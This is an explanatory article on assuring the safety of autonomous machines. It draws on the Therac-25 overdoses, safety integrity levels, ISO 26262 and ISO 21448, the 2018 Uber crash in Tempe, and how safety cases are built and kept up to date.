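# Safety-critical autonomous machines and the problem of assuring their behaviour among people

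## What makes a machine safety-critical?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or wrong action can cause death, injury or serious damage. Examples include car brakes, railway signals and airliner flight controls, and in most of these a trained person supervises the machinery and can step in. Driverless taxis, delivery drones, care robots and humanoids can also injure people, but they do much of their work with nobody at the controls. Engineers call such machines autonomous systems, meaning that they sense their surroundings, decide what to do and act without direct human control of each action.

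Autonomy itself is not new. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu et al., 2024) gives the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, where physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. Such railways have good safety records. City streets and hospital wards have no such barriers, and people there do things that designers did not specify in advance.

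A hazard is a state or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. A car drifting out of its lane is a hazard even on an empty road. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Engineers cannot remove every hazard from a two-tonne car moving at motorway speed, so they try to reduce the risk to a level that society will accept.

Companies that build safety-critical machines have to make them safe and show that they have done so. Assurance means both justified confidence that a system has a stated property and the work that produces this confidence. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides assurance into two jobs, ensuring safety and demonstrating it. A company may build a machine that would never hurt anyone and still have no good grounds for believing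 that it is safe. Companies usually set out such grounds in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six people in the United States and Canada, some of whom died. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had installed only eleven of the machines. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

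For shallow tumours, the machine sent a low-current beam of electrons straight into the patient, and magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it turned the electrons into X-rays with a metal target and evened them out with a cone-shaped filter. The filter absorbed so much that this mode needed roughly 100 times the current. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. *Medical Devices*, Leveson's appendix to the 1995 textbook *Safeware*, explains that the basic hazard of all such dual-mode machines is that the strong beam may come on when the turntable is in the wrong place, with nothing to weaken it before it reaches the patient.

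In March 1986, an experienced operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. After the first entry, the machine's program had begun setting the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. It cleared an internal flag too early, so it stopped checking for edits during most of that time. One routine positioned the turntable for electrons, but another had already set the beam for X-rays. No part of the program compared the two settings, and the screen showed "beam ready" despite the mismatch.

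The patient was due 180 rads. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in under a second to about one square centimetre. The radiation overwhelmed the dose monitors, so the console showed an underdose, and the operator pressed the key to proceed, which turned the beam on again. The man died five months later. The same sequence of keystrokes had already led to a second patient's death at the clinic that spring.

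An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class arrived, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, he traced this to the unusual ways students edited the entries. As Leveson and Turner explain, the Therac-20 had independent protective circuits that kept the beam off when the settings were wrong. When AECL designed the Therac-25, it decided not to duplicate all of these hardware interlocks and relied on software for much of the protection they had provided. That decision made the software safety-critical, because an error that had only blown fuses on the Therac-20 could now kill a patient, with no other safeguard to stop the beam.

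Correcting the error did not make the machine safe. In January 1987 a different software error caused a patient in Yakima, Washington, to receive an overdose. A one-byte counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass through the set-up routine, and the program skipped its check of the turntable whenever the counter was at zero. The operator happened to press "set" while the counter was at zero. According to Leveson and Turner, the US Food and Drug Administration then concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation, and it required a hardware interlock on the turntable.

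The Therac-25's software was reliable by ordinary standards. It had worked tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone, and Leveson argues that AECL took this record as proof of safety. But reliability is the likelihood that a system does what its specification requires for as long as it should, while safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. The Therac-20 in Chicago, for example, was unreliable because it blew fuses, but it hurt nobody.

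A machine can also be dangerous while doing exactly what its specification requires. A factory arm instructed to swing to a point at full speed will do so even if a technician's head is in the way, without any part of it failing. Leveson (2017), in the thirty-year retrospective *The Therac-25*, says that nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements rather than errors in implementing them, but gives no count. If the claim is right, the Therac-25 is a slightly misleading model, because its coding errors were real and, by Leveson and Turner's own account, unusual among computer-related accidents. Checking code against a specification would have helped in Tyler, but it would not protect the technician, because the arm already meets its specification.

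### How engineers grade criticality

For each function of a dangerous machine, engineers ask how bad the consequences of a failure could be. They then set a limit on how often that failure may happen, with stricter limits for worse consequences.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety equipment, has four safety integrity levels (SIL). A level applies to a particular safety function, such as a light curtain stopping a press when a hand comes near. For functions in frequent or continuous use, each level sets a range for dangerous failures per hour. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a manufacturer's guide to the related standard for machinery, lists the same ranges for the first three levels.

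| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

A hundred thousand hours is just over 11 years of continuous running, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years. For protection that acts once a year or less, such as an emergency shut-off valve, the standard limits failures per demand instead. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, gives the limits as one dangerous failure in 10 demands for SIL 1 and one in 10,000 for SIL 4.

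Aviation works from the severity of the outcome. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aeroplanes, allows "major" failure conditions, which significantly reduce safety margins, about once in 100,000 flight hours. "Hazardous" ones, which may kill a small number of people, may occur about once in 10 million hours. For "catastrophic" ones, with multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, the limit is one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where this last figure comes from. The aim is less than one accident in 10 million hours from all systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of the allowance:

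10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and designers must assume that any single component can fail, however unlikely that seems. If we count software as a component, as Leveson and Turner say engineers should, the Therac-25 would not have met this requirement.

The figures in Pilz's guide cover random hardware failures, which come from wear and chance. Software does not wear out. A software fault is present from the start and takes effect when particular inputs occur, so the standards mostly respond to higher criticality by requiring stricter development and checking of the code. AECL ignored this difference in its 1983 safety analysis. It gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, apparently counting only hardware faults, and did not justify the number. Leveson concludes that such calculations do more harm than good where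 software is involved. The FAA does use the numbers, but only to support engineering judgement. A separate difficulty is whether any amount of testing could confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

### Controllability without a driver

Car makers grade criticality differently. Their standard, ISO 26262, rates each hazardous event on severity (S1 to S3, from light injuries to fatal ones), exposure (E1 to E4, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter) and controllability (C1 to C3, how easily the people involved could avoid the harm). C1 means at least 99 per cent of drivers would normally cope, C2 at least 90 per cent, and C3 fewer than that. Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard sets the level in a table, which gives the same result as adding the three numbers. A total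 of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a steering fault could kill (S3) in a situation that arises on most journeys (E4). If nearly every driver could correct it with a firm hand on the wheel (C1), the ratings add up to 8 and the steering must meet level B. Without a driver, controllability is rated C3, the total rises to 10 and the same steering must meet level D.

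The ratings in effect relied on the driver as a safety device. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that the standard was written with human drivers in mind, for equipment such as airbags and stability control. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) applied the standard to a system that keeps a car in its lane, and found that some hazards can have different levels depending on how much of the driving is automated. It also treated a driver who stops paying attention as foreseeable misuse, so controllability can fail even with someone in the driver's seat.

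A pedestrian may still jump clear of a driverless car, and a passenger may find a stop button, but neither is a sound basis for a controllability rating. Rating every hazard C3 would fix the calculation but leave a practical problem. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* explains that the automation must now handle malfunctions that a human driver used to handle. A supplier may have rated a brake part on the assumption that a driver would notice a soft pedal and slow down. If a company puts that part in a driverless car and cites its certificate, it relies on the same assumption without noticing. Exposure and severity may also change, since a taxi that works all day in a city centre meets different situations from a family car.

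The FAA defines its severity classes partly by how a failure affects the crew. A failure counts as hazardous if it leaves the pilots too overloaded to do their work reliably. That part of the definition can't be applied to an aircraft with no pilots.

### From sensing to acting

McDermid and colleagues divide the work of an autonomous system into a repeating cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. A sensor measures some property of the surroundings, such as air pressure, and the system derives something more useful from it, such as altitude. The measured and derived properties together form the system's world model, a picture of where it is and what is around it. The system uses this model to choose a course of action. Acting changes the surroundings, and the cycle starts again. In a self-driving car, the sensors are cameras, radar and laser scanners, and the world model holds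 the positions of lanes, vehicles and people. Harm can result from an error in the world model, such as a missing cyclist, or from a bad decision based on an accurate model.

Learned components now handle much of an autonomous machine's perception and some of its decision-making. A learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training data instead of written rules. The network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. Developers give it examples, such as street photographs in which people have marked every pedestrian, and a training program adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs match the marks. The network can then label pedestrians in photographs that were not in its training data, even though nobody has written down what a pedestrian looks like.

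Whether a neural network is safety-critical depends on how it is used, not on anything inside it. A network that misses a pedestrian in a phone's photo album leaves a picture out of a search, but the same mistake by the same network can kill someone if a car brakes on its output. McDermid and colleagues make the same point about whole machines. A humanoid robot in a retirement home may be physically identical to one in a factory, but the hazards and precautions differ. A programming error shared by the Therac-20 and Therac-25 was an earlier example. An assurance claim must therefore specify a setting, and a good record in one setting is weak evidence for another.

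### What traditional assurance takes for granted

The older methods assume that engineers can write a complete specification and inspect the logic that carries it out, and that a competent human is in charge. Autonomy weakens all of these assumptions, though more in some machines than in others.

A railway can be specified almost completely. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review of ways to detect unfamiliar inputs, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) observe that traditional assurance needs most of the safety knowledge in advance. For a machine that operates in public, some of that knowledge is missing and the goals are vague. McDermid and colleagues use the example of driving from York to London. A person told to do this fills in thousands of details on the way, such as how much room to give a wobbling cyclist. When a machine drives,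 those details have to come from its designers or its training data.

Investigators could explain the Therac-25 accidents because they could inspect the program's logic. They could point to a flag that the program cleared too early and a counter that rolled over at 256, and AECL could change those lines. A neural network that overlooks a cyclist has no corresponding line to change. Its developers can retrain it and measure whether it does better, but that is a different kind of evidence from finding the fault in the code.

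Competent operators were never as dependable as the paperwork implied. In Tyler, the operator sat outside a shielded room with the video monitor unplugged and the intercom broken, and the console showed an underdose. Yet the hospital's physicist, working with that operator, reproduced the fault after AECL's engineers had failed to. With an autonomous machine, detecting that something is wrong and stopping in time has to be part of the design.

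## Why can safe behaviour in an open environment not be fully specified?

To build a machine that stops when something is wrong, engineers first have to write down what counts as wrong. For a fenced railway, they can write a nearly complete list. A city street is an open environment, one that is too varied or changes too much to describe fully at design time. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls this an "open context" and argues that writing a complete specification for one is very difficult, if not impossible.

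### The gap between intentions and requirements

Suppose a company wants its driverless car to pass cyclists considerately. Its engineers must turn that wish into requirements, such as leaving at least 1.5 metres of space. The car could leave 1.5 metres and still pass just as the cyclist glances back and swings out around a pothole. It would meet its requirement without doing what the company wanted. Burton and colleagues call the difference between the intended and specified functionality the semantic gap. They trace it to the surroundings, the system itself and the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

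Road users in cities vary in shape, speed and ability, and the mix keeps changing. A specification written in 2015 would probably have left out rented electric scooters, which spread through many cities a few years later.

The system's own complexity also makes safe behaviour hard to specify. A self-driving car combines several kinds of sensor so that each can compensate for weaknesses in the others, and its software has to reconcile their readings. Learned components also produce graded outputs. In an example from Burton and colleagues, a neural network rates an object in one video frame as 83 per cent likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it rates the object as 26 per cent likely to be a pedestrian and 67 per cent likely to be a road sign. "Brake for pedestrians" has no clear meaning for such a car until someone decides what it should do when the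 classification changes like this between frames.

When a car has no driver to take over in the hardest cases, its designers have to decide what it does in every situation, including those with no completely safe option. Burton and McDermid (2023) add in *Closing the gaps* that the people affected by a system may have competing aims and may disagree about how much risk is tolerable. Designers therefore have no agreed behaviour to specify in some situations.

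Burton and colleagues argue that developers who train the car on examples of good driving still face the problem, because they must then show that the learned behaviour matches an intention they never managed to specify.

The gap is wider for some tasks than for others. Burton and McDermid compare a function that reads speed-limit signs and warns the driver with one that recognises pedestrians for a self-driving car in a city. The sign-reading function is much easier to assure, because speed-limit signs follow published designs and a driver can ignore a false warning.

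### The operational design domain

Companies narrow the gap by limiting a machine to stated conditions, such as certain places, roads, weather and speeds, which are called its operational design domain. A motorway driving system may work only on certain stretches, in good weather and without overtaking, while a driverless taxi may have to stay inside an area its operator has mapped in detail. Each restriction makes the machine less useful, as Burton and colleagues point out.

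Conditions can also change during a journey. A taxi may set off in sunshine and drive into heavy rain, or reach a road that is open on its map but has been closed by the police. By then it is in traffic with a passenger on board, so it has to recognise that it has left its domain and find somewhere safe to stop. Burton and McDermid note that recommendations drafted at the United Nations include recognising the domain's boundary, and that the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles contains similar requirements.

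Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, relied on a person to enforce some of their operational limits. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, Uber allowed its cars to drive themselves at up to 45 mph on mapped routes, by day or night, but not in heavy rain or snow. The software would not engage away from a mapped route, but the operator in the driver's seat had to enforce the weather limits. Koopman (2024) lists enforcing operational limits among the jobs that designers must reassign once there is no human driver.

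A machine can't always tell which side of a limit it is on. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a car trained on dry and wet roads that comes to a damp one after the rain has stopped. The car may treat the road as fully dry or fully wet, more or less arbitrarily. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is itself an unsolved problem.

Defining a domain also leaves most of what can happen inside it unspecified. Even a dry, well-lit street on a mapped route can have a loose horse or a mattress on it.

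### Hazards without faults

ISO 26262, the car makers' standard for grading criticality, deals with malfunctions and assumes that a car is safe when it works as intended. Its companion standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), covers cases where that assumption fails. It deals with functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken but the system as designed is not good enough for the situation.

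Some insufficiencies are in the specification. A 2021 draft ISO standard gives the example of a car that cannot handle uncommon road signs because nobody specified them. The factory arm that strikes a technician while following its instructions has the same kind of flaw, although the standard covers only road vehicles. Others are in performance, as when a camera cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. The low sun is a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour.

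The standard sorts scenarios into four areas.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: engineers know of the scenario and the car copes | Area 2: engineers know of the scenario and the car may do harm |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has thought of the scenario, but the car would cope | Area 3: nobody has thought of the scenario and the car may do harm |

Engineers shrink Area 2 by improving the design or restricting its use. They shrink Area 3 by searching for dangerous scenarios, which move into Area 2 once found so that engineers can work on them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates part of this search. Software generates layouts with features such as clutter, narrow passages and blocked views, and runs them in a simulator. If the navigation software breaks a safety limit, the layout counts as a newly found Area 3 scenario.

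Koopman objects in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) that simulation can test only what people have thought of. Generating scenarios automatically partly addresses this because it can produce combinations nobody imagined, but only from elements that someone put into the simulator.

A company can never eliminate every unknown hazardous scenario (Area 3), so ISO 21448 requires it to show that the remaining risk from these scenarios meets its acceptance criteria, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. The company must also keep monitoring its cars after release. Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for this risk. They expect some unknown triggering conditions to remain in any complex system, especially those arising from interactions between the system's state and its surroundings.

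### How many kinds of surprise are there?

A company might try to deal with unforeseen situations by driving many test miles and fixing whatever goes wrong. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues that this may fail even if every fix works. The outcome depends on how many kinds of surprise the world contains. Two hypothetical worlds illustrate this, with a company driving 10 million test miles in each.

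| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once per | 1 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | about 100 | about 100 |
| Different kinds met | almost certainly all 10 | about 100 |
| Surprises per million miles before fixes | 10 | 10 |
| Surprises per million miles after fixes | close to 0 | 9.99 |

In World A, the company meets each kind about ten times, fixes all of them and has almost no surprises left. In World B, it can expect to meet any given kind only 0.001 times in 10 million miles. With 100,000 kinds, that still adds up to 100 surprises, but nearly all of them are different:

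100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1 per cent.

Fixing every kind of surprise the company has met therefore removes about 0.1 per cent of future surprises. To halve the rate of surprises in World B, the company would have to drive about 7 billion miles.

In Koopman's original version, which used larger numbers, a billion test miles in World B raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million. Statisticians would say that World B has a heavy tail, meaning that very many events, each rare, together make up a large share of the total.

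The company can tell which world it is in by checking its records for repeated surprises, because the same few recur in World A and almost every one is new in World B. The number of surprises alone does not distinguish the two. On real roads, some surprises are common and others very rare, and whether one counts as a repeat also depends on how engineers group them. They might count a flooded underpass and a flooded car park as one kind of surprise or two.

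In 2018 Koopman put a question mark beside the heavy tail of unusual cases on his slide, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) said only that it "could" defeat the method of driving, failing and fixing. He is firmer in his later essay, where he writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and realised that there are too many unusual cases to catch them all. This is his informed judgement of the industry, not a measurement of how many such cases there are.

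The example also assumes that each fix prevents exactly one kind of surprise. If training on one flooded street helps a car with floods in general, World B becomes safer faster than calculated. But a fix may also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, train its cars to stop for school buses. Many robotaxi mishaps involve fairly common situations like this one, as Tech Brew (2026) points out. Koopman therefore defines an edge case as something missing or scarce in the training data, even if it is familiar to people. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

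### Why people make it harder

People give one another signals whose meaning depends on context. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. In both cases a camera records a person, a pole and a stop sign. In the first case, a car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go. In the second, it should wait for the worker to turn the sign to "slow". A school crossing guard's stop paddle means "stay stopped" when held out, but nothing when it hangs at the guard's side.

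Some customs are local. In Pittsburgh, drivers turning left often go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green, and the other drivers let them. Koopman's list of things to know about a place also includes families walking to worship on Friday evenings and students running across a busy road from the bus just before classes start.

People also respond to the machine. Burton and colleagues expect human behaviour to change as automated vehicles become common, so data collected beforehand may no longer describe the streets well. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always give way, more of them may step out without looking. Some responses are hostile. Passing pedestrians vandalised two of Uber's stopped test cars.

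And people break rules. A designer who assumes that pedestrians use crosswalks will be right most of the time.

### The Tempe crash

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Its operator was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

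The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The NTSB reconstructed what happened next from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
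| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The system used an object's type and past positions to predict where the object would go. Whenever it changed the type, it discarded the past positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects with no history of movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally assumed that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane.

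Uber's designers had also made no allowance for jaywalking. The system could assign a likely goal to other road users, but it assigned none to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

With 1.5 seconds left before the impact, the system planned to steer around the woman to the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay in such emergencies because it was worried about violent braking for false alarms. During that second, the system was meant to check the hazard or the operator was meant to take over, but no alarm told the operator that the delay had begun. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, braking within Uber's limits could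 not prevent the crash. The system was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

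The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up with one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or lessen the impact, and it named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. Other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

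The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. In ISO 21448's terms, the crash involved functional insufficiencies in how the system classified the woman and in what Uber had specified about people crossing the road.

Koopman's heavy tail of rare events does little to explain the Uber crash. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, and the cars had already travelled this route about 50,000 times. Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but did not design the software to account for them.

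After the crash, Uber changed its software to consider that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk and to keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it. It also removed the braking delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Since Uber made these changes in response to this crash, the result is weak evidence about how the car would handle a different one. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

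### Human drivers have no full specification either

Nobody writes a full specification for human drivers. Arizona law requires them to "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway", and drivers must work out what due care means in each case. A driving test covers only a few of the situations a new driver will face, and Koopman accepts that "Humans have edge cases too".

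Society lets people drive even though none of them could provide a complete specification of safe behaviour, so it can't reasonably demand one from a machine. But a driving test is less informative about a machine than about a person, because examiners already know a great deal about a human candidate. Someone who has grown up among other people knows that a child may follow a ball into the road, even if the examiner never asks. Koopman argues that people can also sense that something is wrong before they know what it is, and slow down to give themselves time to respond. Passing the same test shows only that a machine can handle the situations in it, so its makers need other evidence for the rest. The case for requiring that evidence would be weaker if driving systems could be shown to cope with unfamiliar situations as people do.

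A flaw in a shared program is present in every car that runs it, whereas a poor human driver endangers people around only one car. Human judgement does not guarantee safety either. The operator in the Tempe crash held a licence, had completed a three-week training course and had ridden the route 73 times with the system driving.

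## How does a safety case argue that an autonomous system is safe?

In a safety case, a company preparing to release an autonomous machine explains why all its evidence together justifies the release. That evidence may include brake tests, simulation results, design reviews and a record of test miles. The explanation is needed because each piece of evidence shows something narrower than safety. A brake test, for example, gives the stopping distance of one machine on one surface.

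### From checklists to arguments

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces safety cases to British rules of the 1980s that required chemical sites to report their hazards and how they controlled them. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases for the North Sea too. Cullen preferred rules that set goals over rules that prescribed solutions, and wanted each operator to argue how its platform met those goals.

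Checklists work well when products are alike and engineers know which precautions are effective. Standards such as IEC 61508 have tables of development measures for each safety integrity level, written for software that people program line by line. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) points out that the standards don't state how effective each measure is. An engineer who wants to use a neural network therefore can't work out which new measures would be as effective as the listed ones.

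Copying the numerical targets doesn't help either. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned components on common classification tasks at between one in 10 and one in 1,000, whereas SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Engineers who use such a component have to argue that the rest of the machine compensates for its errors.

An auditor with a checklist can confirm that every required document exists. The committee that wrote the standard decided that those documents were enough to show that a machine is safe, usually without recording why. This matters little until a machine breaks one of the committee's assumptions, such as that safety functions are simple. In a safety case, the developer has to write down the argument that the machine is safe, so others can challenge it. Developers still often cite compliance with a standard's checklist as one piece of evidence in that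 argument.

### A delivery robot crosses a pavement

A safety case consists of claims, each of which is either true or false. The context states which machine and conditions a claim covers. Its authors split large claims into smaller ones until evidence can support each small claim directly, and the reasoning behind each split is called a strategy. Assumptions are statements that the argument relies on without proof. Many engineers draw these elements as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

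Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot gate to a van at the kerb, across a pavement 3.5 metres wide. The robot is 1 metre long and travels at 1 metre per second. The top claim is that it is safe enough to make this crossing. The context is this one gate, with a clear view along the pavement, in dry weather and daylight. The strategy is to deal with each hazard in turn, and this fragment of the safety case covers two.

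| Hazard | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is still moving when someone reaches its path | It detects everyone within 6 metres of its path | Trials at the gate with adults, children and wheelchair users, scored separately |
| | It stops within 1.5 seconds of detecting someone | Brake tests with a full load, judged by the slowest stop |
| | Stopping in 1.5 seconds is soon enough | A calculation from the speed of people on the pavement |
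| The robot stops on the pavement and forces someone into the road | A stopped robot leaves room for a wheelchair | Measurements of the site and the robot |
| | Staff remove a stranded robot within two minutes | Timed drills at busy and quiet hours |

For the second hazard, the robot's worst position is halfway across, where it leaves 1.25 metres free on each side, which is enough for a wheelchair.

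The calculation for the first hazard depends on an assumption, that nobody comes along the pavement faster than 3 metres per second, a gentle jog. In the 1.5 seconds that the robot needs to stop, such a person covers

3 × 1.5 = 4.5 metres.

The top claim can be false even if every test result in the table is correct. The robot can detect a person at 6 metres and still fail to stop in time, because someone on an electric scooter travelling at 5 metres per second covers that distance in 1.2 seconds and arrives while the robot is still moving.

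Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. The robot's argument is valid but unsound because the scooter makes one of its premises false, which no amount of extra brake testing would reveal.

Once the company has written down the assumption, it can address it, for example by fitting longer-range sensors or posting an attendant at the gate. Adler and Klaes give a similar example of a system that finds workers with an infrared camera. The system depends on the camera detecting body heat through clothing, so the factory may have to restrict what people wear.

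The fragment is also weak because it deals with each hazard in turn, which works only if the list of hazards is complete. Its list leaves out a parcel falling on someone's foot and the robot rolling past the van into traffic.

### York's method, stage by stage

SACE, the University of York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, is a method for building the safety case while the machine is still being designed. It has eight stages, and at the end of each, engineers fill in a pattern, which is a piece of argument with blanks for the details of their machine.

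Stage 1 is to define what the machine will do on its own and in which operational design domain, then check that the description is detailed enough. For an office robot, listing "walls" and "doors" is too coarse because a laser scanner may not detect glass ones. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, Hawkins and colleagues would list children separately from adults.

In Stage 2, engineers search for hazardous scenarios. They split each task into steps and find the points where the machine must decide what to do. They then consider combinations of what is really there, what the machine has detected and what it could do next. Here is part of the guidance's analysis of an office robot with an object in its path.

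| Robot's action | Object detected | Object missed |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at the same speed | Collision | Collision |
| Continues more slowly | Less severe collision | Less severe collision |
| Goes round the object | Safe | Not possible |
| Stops and waits | May block the way | May block the way |

Hawkins and colleagues treat stopping as a possible hazard, although designers often consider it the safe choice. They define the hazardous scenario as the robot keeping its speed and direction with an object in its path. The definition doesn't mention a missed detection, which is only one possible cause. A planning error could also make a robot hit an object it had detected, and engineers who had defined the hazard as a detection failure might not look for that error.

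In stage 3, the engineers specify how the whole machine must behave to keep these scenarios acceptably safe. They may set tighter operating limits that apply after a failure. A shuttle that loses its long-range sensors, for instance, might carry its passengers to a safe place at low speed. This stage also needs a definition of "sufficiently safe", which SACE takes as given.

Stages 4 to 6 repeat at each level of the design, from the whole machine down to its parts. Engineers turn the requirements for one level into requirements for the next, and check that these preserve the original intent. Then they justify their design choices. Adding a second identical sensor, for example, may achieve little because the same conditions will make both fail. Finally, they look for new kinds of failure that the design has introduced, using prompts such as "part of" (the machine detects only part of an object)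 and "erroneous but credible" (the information is wrong but believable). In one of the guidance's examples, a shuttle's cameras work poorly in strong, low sunlight, so the shuttle may drive too close to the footpath.

Stage 7 covers what happens when the machine leaves its operational design domain. The machine may have to recognise the boundary indirectly. One car in the guidance has a rainfall limit but cannot measure rainfall precisely, so it treats its wipers switching to fast as the limit. This is acceptable because the wipers switch before the rain reaches the real limit. In stage 8, engineers check the machine against its requirements by testing, simulation or mathematical proof, and explain why those checks are sufficient.

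The team may have to return to an earlier stage because of something it discovers later. The patterns also require a separate argument that the list of hazardous scenarios is adequate, with evidence such as an independent review. The pavement robot's designers would have had to justify their list of two scenarios. However, SACE stops at deployment, and a hazard such as the scooter may not appear until the following summer.

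### Keeping the case true in service

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, covers the whole life of the machine. Developers must write a safety case, have it independently assessed and work out how each change to the machine affects the case. The standard doesn't dictate the form of the argument or set a pass mark for driving. Much of it consists of "Have you considered this?" prompts, which serve as a checklist of topics for the argument, including refuelling, towing and maintenance.

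Under UL 4600, developers also monitor the safety case with safety performance indicators. Each indicator measures something relevant to a particular claim and has a threshold. Crossing the threshold is a sign that the claim may be false. Indicators serve a different purpose from evidence, which engineers usually gather before release to support a claim.

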